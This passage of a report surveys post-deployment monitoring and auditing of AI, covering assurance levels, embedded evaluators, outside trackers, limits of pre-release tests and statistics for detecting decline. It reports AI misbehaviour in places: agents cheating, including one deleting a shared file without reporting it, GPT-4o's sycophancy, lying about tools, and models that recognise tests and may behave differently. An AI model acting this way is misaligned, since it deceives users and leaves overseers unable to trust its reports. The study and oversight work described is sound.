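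Continuous scrutiny helps only once someone has defined the limit a system must stay within. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that Black defendants were more likely to be wrongly flagged as future reoffenders. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another measure, which asks whether a given score means the same thing for each group. A later analysis supported each claim under its own definition of fairness, so auditing the tool continuously would not have settled the dispute unless the two sides had first agreed on a definition.

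This version specifies how often to check but not who should do it. Vadlamani and colleagues count a company's own teams as possible auditors, and they use NIST's six categories of monitoring as categories of audit. If the developers ran the betting method themselves, an internal auditor would call it monitoring. Outsiders who ran it would face the trade-off between independence and access that Bogen described, because independent researchers and users typically see only a system's inputs and outputs.

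### Graded audits of AI companies

Brundage and colleagues want to give outsiders much of the access that insiders have. Brundage works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent audits of "frontier" developers, whose models are at most a year behind the most capable ones. The auditors would examine the whole company, because a company with a well-controlled public product may also have a riskier internal model. Their standard of independence is stricter than ISO's, since a company's internal audit office would not qualify.

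The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Higher levels require more access and leave the auditors with less to take on trust.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What auditors still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them |
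| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some of the internals of key systems, samples of training and test logs, records of computing use and past incidents, and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not deceiving them |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, any process or decision, all relevant staff, and continuous automated monitoring | That nobody has compromised the monitoring itself |
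| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks |

At AAL-1, auditors might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but they could not say whether the company had an undisclosed model. At AAL-3, they could confirm that no hidden training run had exceeded an agreed size. AAL-4 is meant for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

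Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

Even at the higher levels, only some things would need constant attention. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would continuously track the parts that change fastest, such as the live system's settings. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety filters. If one of them changed, the certificate would be suspended until the auditors had reviewed the change.

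This last idea links monitoring to audits in a practical way, because monitoring would show when an audit's conclusion had expired. A certificate for the triage model could have named the charting software as a condition, and the March update would then have suspended the certificate before the analyst had enough cases to notice a decline. But the auditors would have had to think of the charting software beforehand. They would also have had to decide which changes were large enough to matter, and Brundage and colleagues see no consensus on that. EU regulators have the same difficulty with "substantial modification".

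There is little evidence yet about how well the proposed design works. Evaluators have run early pilots at AAL-1, but nobody has shown that the higher levels catch more problems. Some co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain work from demand for audits.

### Data for governments

Even a perfect audit of one company would miss harms that arise when many organisations use the same model. Imagine that ten employers use AI to screen job applications, and that each tool wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in five. If the tools make their mistakes independently, all ten will reject about one qualified applicant in ten million. If all ten run on one model and make the same mistakes, a fifth of qualified applicants will not get an interview at any of the ten. Each employer's own monitoring would show a 20% error rate in both cases.

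Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments should collect the data needed to detect such patterns. They suggest what governments could start asking companies for, and admit that each request has drawbacks.

| Kind of data | What companies would share | Possible use | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
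| Integration and model use | Number of users, volume of use by sector and region, and downtime | Finding sectors that depend heavily on one model | Competitors could learn where the market has gaps |
| Application use | The purpose of requests, such as therapy or screening CVs; how far the AI uses other tools; anonymised chat logs, with consent | Deciding which uses regulators should examine first | Privacy, and people who agree to share may not be typical |
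| Incidents and impact | Refused requests, closed accounts and reports of harm | Measuring misuse and preventing repeated failures | Companies may look less hard for misuse, and attackers may learn from the data |

Stein and colleagues use "interconnected" to mean that governments should link these kinds of data to each other and to decisions about safeguards. Twenty reports of harm from therapy chatbots would be alarming if 10,000 people used them and much less so if 10 million did. A regulator can't tell which is the case from an incident database alone.

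Governments could ask companies to share the data voluntarily, which is quick and flexible, but the companies that cooperate may not be the ones that most need watching. They could also make sharing compulsory. In the UK, the Digital Economy Act 2017 already lets the national statistics office require businesses to answer surveys. Either way, officials have to know enough to ask for the right figures, so Stein and colleagues advise them to begin with a few requests and learn from the answers. Requesting data from companies works badly for models that people can download and run themselves, since no central company sees how they are used.

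NIST excludes the spread of AI through the economy from its definition of monitoring, while Stein and colleagues treat it as one of the main things to monitor. Under their proposal, officials would look for patterns without reaching a conclusion about any one company, which distinguishes it from an audit. They argue by analogy with medicine and transport, where they consider monitoring at least partly effective. They note that accident investigations have sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries, so collecting data may achieve little where governments can't act on it.

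### Evaluators inside AI companies

In 2026 some AI companies began to accept permanent outside scrutiny, at least in principle. That September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI developer Anthropic, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). As a first step, Amodei proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These "embedded" evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains models as well as the finished models (quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges, 2026).

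Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent. US supervisors station examiners at the largest banks, where they can question staff and read records throughout the year. Similar access to an AI company would let evaluators see events that auditors might be unable to reconstruct later, such as an argument among staff over whether a model was ready for release.

Anthropic adopted the measure without waiting for its competitors. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that had already reviewed several of its risk reports, had begun to receive such access. It also noted that it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team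 has six members, who can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

The consulting firm Accenture will also provide evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there are not yet any standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, or any settled way to fund them.

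In November 2026, Amodei proposed that US law include embedded evaluators (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The proposal lists them separately from "testing and auditing" among five principles for legislation, so Amodei apparently sees them as an addition to audits. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

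Government evaluators would be closer to the banking precedent. A bank can't send its examiners away, and their agency can act against it if they find unsafe practices. METR has no such power. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, and that METR has too few staff for the job. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

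Anthropic has also shown Congress a draft bill that relies on periodic assessments. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess each laboratory, which could pay them as long as payment didn't depend on the results. They would have to report any imminent risk of a disaster named in the bill within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act. Anthropic said the draft reflected proposals it had made since June, before Amodei's first essay, which may explain why it relies on periodic assessment.

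### Gray Swan's public tracker

Outsiders can also test models repeatedly without going inside the company. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 to publish results from 17 sets of safety tests. Its researchers write the tests, run them on new models as they come out, and keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them. By early December the site had reports on 78 models. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), most public data on the safety of AI models come from the developers' own tests, so a common set of outside tests makes companies easier to compare.

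*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios in 11 environments with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8% for its Gemini 3.8 Flash.

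Gray Swan invented the tasks the agents are doing, so this is not monitoring of real use. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% is not an estimate of how often it cheats its customers, who may give it fewer chances to cheat or add safeguards of their own. The figure also describes the model on the day of the test, so if Google changed the filters around it a month later, the score would not reflect the change until Gray Swan tested it again.

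The tracker is best described as evaluation that an outsider repeats with each new release, though it might also fit NIST's broad definition of monitoring. It isn't an audit, because Gray Swan doesn't inspect the developers' records, check whether they follow their own policies, or state a cheating rate that models must meet. A hospital choosing an AI agent could use the scores to compare products, but would have to decide for itself whether a cheating rate of 8.0% was acceptable.

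### Cost, secrecy, privacy and distance

Continuous scrutiny is expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. They propose these audits only for frontier developers, and the largest of those can easily afford them. Anthropic alone expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in its work with Accenture, an average of at least $200 million a year. A small company that sells a triage model to ten hospitals could be ruined by such costs, but it could have an outsider run something like the betting method, which costs little once the hospitals supply the outcomes. It may be harder to find enough qualified auditors than to fund the audits.

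Companies also worry about exposing their secrets, especially if the same auditors work for a competitor. Brundage and colleagues reply that other industries have handled this problem. For example, before a merger, a company may let outsiders study its confidential files in a "clean room", an isolated workspace limited to people who take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. Auditors could work under similar rules, on the developer's premises and with penalties for leaks. Some technical protections are less mature. The nonprofit OpenMined has tested secure evaluation software with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in production.

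Secrecy also raises the harder question of who decides what to remove from a published report. At AAL-3, an oversight body would receive the full version and could check whether a deletion protected a trade secret or just spared the company embarrassment. Readers of METR's reports on Anthropic will not be able to tell which reason applies unless someone independent sees both versions.

Users have a claim to privacy too, and each additional watcher might read their conversations. Much of what Stein and colleagues request is totals, such as the number of users or refused requests, which need not reveal what any individual wrote. For chat logs, they rely on consent and anonymisation. Relying on consent makes the data less accurate, since people who know they are sharing their chats may not be typical users. At the triage hospital, the outside auditor's program could run on the hospital's own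 computers and send out only the score, so no patient record would have to leave the building.

An auditor who is always present may gradually lose their independence. People who share an office for years become friends, and managers may rely on the evaluators instead of doing their own checks. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if it were held to the independence rules for accountants.

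As remedies, Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors own no shares in the company, that people wait before moving between the company and its auditor, and that at AAL-3 someone other than the company pay for the audit. Bank supervisors also rotate examiners between banks. An annual auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a conflict of interest too, and sees much less than an embedded evaluator. But embedded evaluators do not yet have common rules on independence. Until they do, someone who has never worked alongside them should check their work from time to time.

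## How well tests before release predict behaviour in use

Tests before release predict some of an AI system's behaviour in use well, but they are not reliable enough to make monitoring a formality, and it matters who does that monitoring. Even a perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, and several systems have passed their tests and then disappointed the people who used them.

### What a clean test proves

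If a developer runs n independent tests on a chat assistant and finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/n. When the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 0.03%. At a million uses of the assistant a day, that would be up to 300 failures. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but 10,000 tests are too few to establish that. The developer would need three million clean tests to lower the upper bound to one failure a day. Whether the difference matters depends on the kind of failure, since 300 clumsy translations a day would do much less harm than 300 dangerous answers about medication.

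The bound is valid only if the tests are independent. If the 10,000 tests are 100 questions, each reworded 100 times, and the versions of a question succeed or fail together, they count as only 100 tests and the bound rises to 3%.

The calculated bound holds only if the test questions are also a random sample of real use. Suppose 1% of real conversations are with people in distress, the assistant responds badly in a fifth of these, and the test set contains none of them. With a million conversations a day, the assistant would fail 2,000 times a day, almost seven times the calculated maximum. Another million tests of the same kind would lower the bound to 0.0003% without reducing the number of failures.

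Finally, someone has to recognise a failure when it occurs, because bad behaviour of a kind that nobody checks for counts as a pass.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

This last problem affected an update to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI offered in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company ran automated tests of safety and of skills such as mathematics and coding, and had in-house experts try the model. It then ran an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product by giving them to different users. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some experts said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' reaction.

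OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and had recognised the problem by Sunday. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

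None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published principles discouraged it, so more tests of the same kind would not have helped. The A/B test involved real users, so a lack of realism was not the main fault. But it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which a flattering model can easily get. OpenAI had also added those ratings as a reward in training the update, so the A/B test partly measured what the training had encouraged.

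*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues more broadly that clicks, retention and completed tasks show whether a product achieves its operator's goals, but not whether it serves its users in other ways, such as by helping them verify its answers. An operator that monitors only those figures after release can miss the same problems that an A/B test misses.

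OpenAI's monitoring caught within days what its tests had missed. The company added sycophancy tests to its release process only after this failure, and said it would block releases over behavioural problems even if the figures looked good. A sycophancy test would probably have stopped the April update, so the case is partly an argument for better tests, but the new tests won't necessarily reveal the next unexpected problem.

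### The Epic sepsis model

Predictions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seem easier to test because hospitals eventually learn which patients had it. In 2018 the medical software company Epic Systems released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from hospital records, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported how Epic's model performed in 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Outside studies of the model have since found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level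 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Epic's analysis was not necessarily wrong. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the 2021 study's authors explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which the author considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors order them when they already suspect an infection, so the score could rise after someone had noticed the problem. In a test on old records, this could look like a successful prediction, although the warning would have come too late to be useful.

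In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Epic's own tests at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) examined 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had adjusted the model this way, and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. On this measure, the developer's tests predicted performance in use well.

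The AUC doesn't show a hospital where to set the alarm or what share of flagged patients will have sepsis. Catching 60% of sepsis cases would require an alarm threshold of 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. Only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend that each hospital validate the model locally. They also report that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the study that criticised it.

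Even these results may overstate the model's accuracy, because doctors were already seeing its alerts. The study identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, so an alert that prompted a doctor to order both could help get the patient counted as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely, because sepsis rates didn't change after the hospitals switched versions. The triage hospital has the opposite problem, since acting on its model's warnings makes the model look worse.

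A "silent" trial avoids both problems by running the model on live patients without showing anyone the scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did this for 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the AUC fell to 0.75 when they counted only the scores produced before staff ordered a lactate test, an early sign that staff suspected sepsis. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants a warning before its doctors are suspicious.

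### Models that recognise tests

Language models can often distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently as a result, unlike a sepsis model, which calculates its score the same way for test cases and real patients.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which a separate instance of GPT-5.2 read transcripts of the model's work and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

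These figures show what the model can recognise when asked, but it mentions the possibility of a test much less often without prompting. In tests designed to reveal misbehaviour such as scheming or cheating, GPT-5.2's written reasoning stated that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The true rates could be higher, because a model may not write down everything that influences it.

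A model's ability to recognise tests distorts the results only if it behaves differently when it recognises one. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. For example, if a model misbehaves only when it does not recognise a test, and it recognises 98.9% of them, only about 110 of 10,000 tests would show how it behaves in real use. If it did not misbehave in any of those 110, the upper bound on its failure rate in use would be about 2.7%, instead of the 0.03% it would be if all 10,000 tests were informative. If it recognised every test, the results would not show anything about its behaviour in use.

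Developers can't solve this by telling the model that it is in real use. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models given this instruction still estimated a 15% to 55% probability that they were being tested. Their estimates were similar or higher without the instruction.

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between tasks that make a model suspect it is being tested and artificial environments that do so. If real users set the same tasks, the model will be equally suspicious in use, so the test remains representative. The problem is clues that appear only in the test environment, because the model may behave differently without them. The institute therefore compares its tests with records of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

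### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI has turned real conversations into tests, which its researchers described in December 2025 as "production evaluations". Williams and colleagues later compared forecasts from such tests with what happened after release.

To forecast a new model's behaviour in use, researchers took conversations between users and the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on real replies to see whether the forecast was right. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data, and OpenAI removed identifying information first.

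GPT-5.2 recognised far fewer of these replayed conversations as tests. The study's three measures of test awareness were all within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as incidents per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, in use |
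|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Over three releases, when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where OpenAI also had conventional tests, made from prompts that had caused trouble before, the new method predicted 12 of 13 large changes correctly and the conventional tests predicted 7.

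The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live system. They estimate that testing in a perfect copy of the live system would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

On average, the forecasts were no more accurate than a much simpler method, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 where the rate changed a lot, but a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change a lot. The forecasts in the table use a method that the team improved after GPT-5.4 came out, though before looking at the results. The forecasts that the team registered before the release did not beat the simpler method either.

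The simple method's success is an argument for monitoring, because OpenAI knew the previous model's rates only from measuring them in use. The replay method also needs recent conversations. Better prediction of this kind therefore makes monitoring more valuable, because monitoring supplies the data for later tests.

A good forecast can also go out of date quickly. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour varied more within the life of one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI's changes to the model's instructions and other settings may have caused some of this variation, and a test before release would not have covered them.

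Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. The team repeated its forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts from public data can still give a rough idea of which problems are common, and an outside evaluator could use them to compare companies.

AI agents are harder to test in this way because their actions depend on files, websites and other programs. Running an unreleased agent on the real ones could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had a language model imitate the responses of these tools, using records of about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. When the model had access to the original session, the code and similar past responses, another model could hardly tell the imitated responses from real ones.

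A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. OpenAI still considers conventional tests better for very rare but severe risks, because testers can search for them deliberately.

### Forecasting rare failures

A developer may be able to estimate the risk of a failure that it has never seen. A language model can answer the same request in different ways, so it may refuse to give instructions for making a poison almost every time and still have a small chance of giving them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the chance of a harmful answer to each request, rather than recording only whether the model refused. For a particular harmful answer, they can calculate this chance directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word or part of a word.

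They then look at the most dangerous requests in the sample. In many cases, the risk from the worst request rises in a regular way as the number of requests grows. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent halves. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 10,000 will have a 1 in 100 chance and the worst of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. The developer can therefore predict a serious failure from 1,000 requests that all ended in refusals.

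In practice, the exponent need not halve. The researchers rescale both the risks and the number of requests, fit a straight line to the ten highest risks, and extend it to larger numbers of requests. This method is based on extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic models. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse tests. This is accurate enough to distinguish a 1 in 10 risk from a 1 in 10,000 risk, but not three failures a day from thirty. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they encourage developers to release models that are not ready.

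The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the tests, whereas popular models handle billions of requests. They also depend on people making the same kinds of requests in use as in the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) obtained reliable forecasts with a related approach, but split a single set of 7,725 prompts into a test part and a "deployment" part. The result doesn't show how reliable the forecasts would be if users' requests changed.

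Jones and colleagues suggest also using their method after release. An operator could keep measuring the riskiest requests it receives and forecast how much longer the system could run before a failure became likely. It would correct the forecast with new data as users' behaviour changed.

This works less well against attackers, who don't choose their requests at random. A weakness that affects one random prompt in a billion may hardly matter until someone finds and publishes it. After that, it can cause a failure every time someone uses it.

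### NIST's mathematical argument

In May 2026, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a mathematical proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy* that no fixed set of safeguards can protect an AI system against every malicious prompt. NIST announced the proof in June and concluded that organisations should give up "one and done" security and keep monitoring and updating their systems.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), the earlier version of the paper, represents every safeguard as a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof the program can verify. According to the main theorem, for any checker there is a true statement about the prohibited prompts that it will not accept, whatever proof it is given.

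The main version assumes unlimited prompt length, unlimited computing power and infinitely many prohibited prompts. The last assumption is reasonable when prompts can be any length, because anyone can make a new, longer prohibited prompt by adding harmless text to an existing one. A second version covers real systems, which limit prompt length, and assumes that a system has far fewer rules than there are possible malicious prompts.

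The proof adapts a 1974 argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which is based on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It uses the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n". Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many prohibited prompts.

A program could search through all these prompts and all possible proofs until the checker confirms the statement for some x, and then output x. The program needs some fixed code and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. If n is a million, that is 20 bits. For a large enough n, the whole program is much shorter than n bits. If it ever found an x, it would be a short program that outputs a prompt only long programs can output, which is a contradiction. So the checker can never confirm the statement for any prompt,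 even though it is true of infinitely many.

The unprovable statement is about the length of computer programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful or gets past the safeguards. The prompts in the proof are ones that the policy blocks. A filter that refused every prompt would be completely secure, yet the theorem would apply to it too. Vassilev's conclusion that every policy can be evaded by some prompt therefore doesn't follow from the theorem alone.

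Vassilev also gives stronger, practical reasons for that conclusion. Ordinary language is ambiguous, so attackers can hide a request in a poem, a role-play or a series of innocent questions. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which Zou and colleagues found that attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. Any useful system also has to accept too wide a variety of prompts for anyone to test them all.

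Even if every useful system has a weakness, the theorem does not show whether one attack in ten would succeed or one in a trillion. NIST wants to make attacks so expensive that attackers give up, but the proof does not establish how much a successful attack costs. Only tests and experience can show whether regular updates raise that cost enough.

The theorem also gives no reason to think that monitoring would catch the attacks that safeguards miss. Vassilev counts monitoring as a safeguard, so any limit the theorem places on filters applies to monitoring too. NIST's recommended approach doesn't depend on monitoring alone. It calls for specialists to test constantly for new attacks, including after release, for developers to update the safeguards against them, and for operators to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

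## What monitoring can and cannot detect

Monitoring is good at finding failures that are frequent, easy to recognise and visible in the operator's records. It can take weeks to detect a small rise in errors, and nearly all alarms are false when the misuse being sought is very rare. Some harms never appear in the operator's records.

### From choosing a measure to acting on it

Suppose that an insurer uses a model to approve or reject 2,000 travel claims a day. (Like the triage hospital, the insurer is imaginary.) Monitoring the model takes six steps:

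1. Choose a measure. The insurer picks the error rate, meaning the share of decisions that an experienced claims handler would reverse.
2. Set a baseline and a threshold. The model got 2% of decisions wrong in the tests before release, and the insurer considers 3% unacceptable.
3. Collect data. Claims handlers recheck 50 randomly chosen decisions a day.
4. Test for change. An analyst calculates whether there are more errors than chance would explain.
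5. Escalate. The analyst reports the result to someone with authority over the model.
6. Act. That person repairs, restricts or suspends the model, or records a reason for leaving it alone.

The bank in the credit example took the first four steps correctly but failed at the fifth, when the head of lending closed the alerts. Participants in NIST's workshops already had trouble with the second step. Rao and colleagues report that one participant asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and that participants wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction.

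The choice of measure limits what the later steps can find. An insurer that counts only wrong decisions won't notice that customers wait longer for an answer or that someone has learned to submit fake receipts. Each of NIST's six categories of monitoring needs its own measures.

### How long a small decline takes to find

Suppose the insurer's error rate rises from 2% to 3%. The analyst wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of rechecked decisions this takes is approximately

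n = [1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)]² / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,400

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. In 1,400 decisions, the analyst would expect 28 errors at the old rate and 42 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 37.

At 50 rechecks a day, this takes four weeks. If the insurer also has to wait 30 days to learn whether a decision was right, perhaps because customers need time to appeal, the alarm comes after about eight weeks. By then the model has made more than 1,100 extra wrong decisions.

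Smaller changes take much longer to detect. A rise from 2% to 2.5% would take about 5,200 rechecks, or 15 weeks. It also takes longer to detect that the model has become worse for one group of customers. If the group makes up a tenth of all claims, only five of the daily rechecks concern it, and a rise from 2% to 3% within the group would take 40 weeks to detect.

If an analyst tested each day's 50 decisions separately, false alarms would accumulate, as they would for an auditor who tested the triage model every week. With a 5% false alarm rate per independent test, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. The analyst could make each daily test strict enough to keep the chance of any false alarm in the month below 5%, but an alarm would then require six errors in a single day. If an insurer's error rate had risen to 3%, the chance of an alarm within the month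 would be only about one in ten.

Sequential tests, such as the auditor's betting method, avoid this by accumulating evidence from day to day under a single 5% limit. The score still starts at 1 and triggers an alarm at 20, but each wrong decision now multiplies it by 0.03/0.02, or 1.5, and each correct one by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

If the rate has risen to 3%, the score takes about four weeks on average to reach 20, roughly as long as the single large test takes. But if the rate has jumped to 6%, the score gets there in only four or five days. The analyst doesn't have to decide beforehand whether to look for a sudden failure or a slow one.

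A CUSUM (cumulative sum) control chart does not need its score restarted after a long good period, because its running total never falls below its starting point. However, a chart that runs for long enough will eventually give a false alarm, and its designer has to choose how long that should take on average.

### Drift with and without harm

Correct answers often arrive late, so many operators also track the data going into the model, which they can see at once. A change in the data is called drift, and it comes in several kinds. If x stands for the inputs and y for the correct answer, statisticians distinguish them as follows:

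- In input drift, or "covariate shift", the distribution of x changes but the relation between x and y does not. The triage hospital starts to see more patients over 80, but an 80-year-old with given vital signs is as likely to need intensive care as before.
- In label shift, the share of each outcome changes, while the cases within each outcome look the same. Flu season brings more severe cases, which resemble the severe cases of the summer.
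- In concept drift, the relation between x and y changes. The hospital adopts a guideline that sends some heart patients to intensive care sooner, so the same vital signs now lead to a different outcome.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a standard way to look for drift in a single numerical input, such as patient age. For every age, the analyst compares the share of last year's patients who were that age or younger with the same share for this month's patients. The test uses the largest gap between the two shares. With 1,000 patients in each group and no real change, that gap exceeds about 6 percentage points only 5% of the time. If 40% of last year's patients were 50 or younger and only 31% of this month's are, the 9-point gap is large enough to count as drift.

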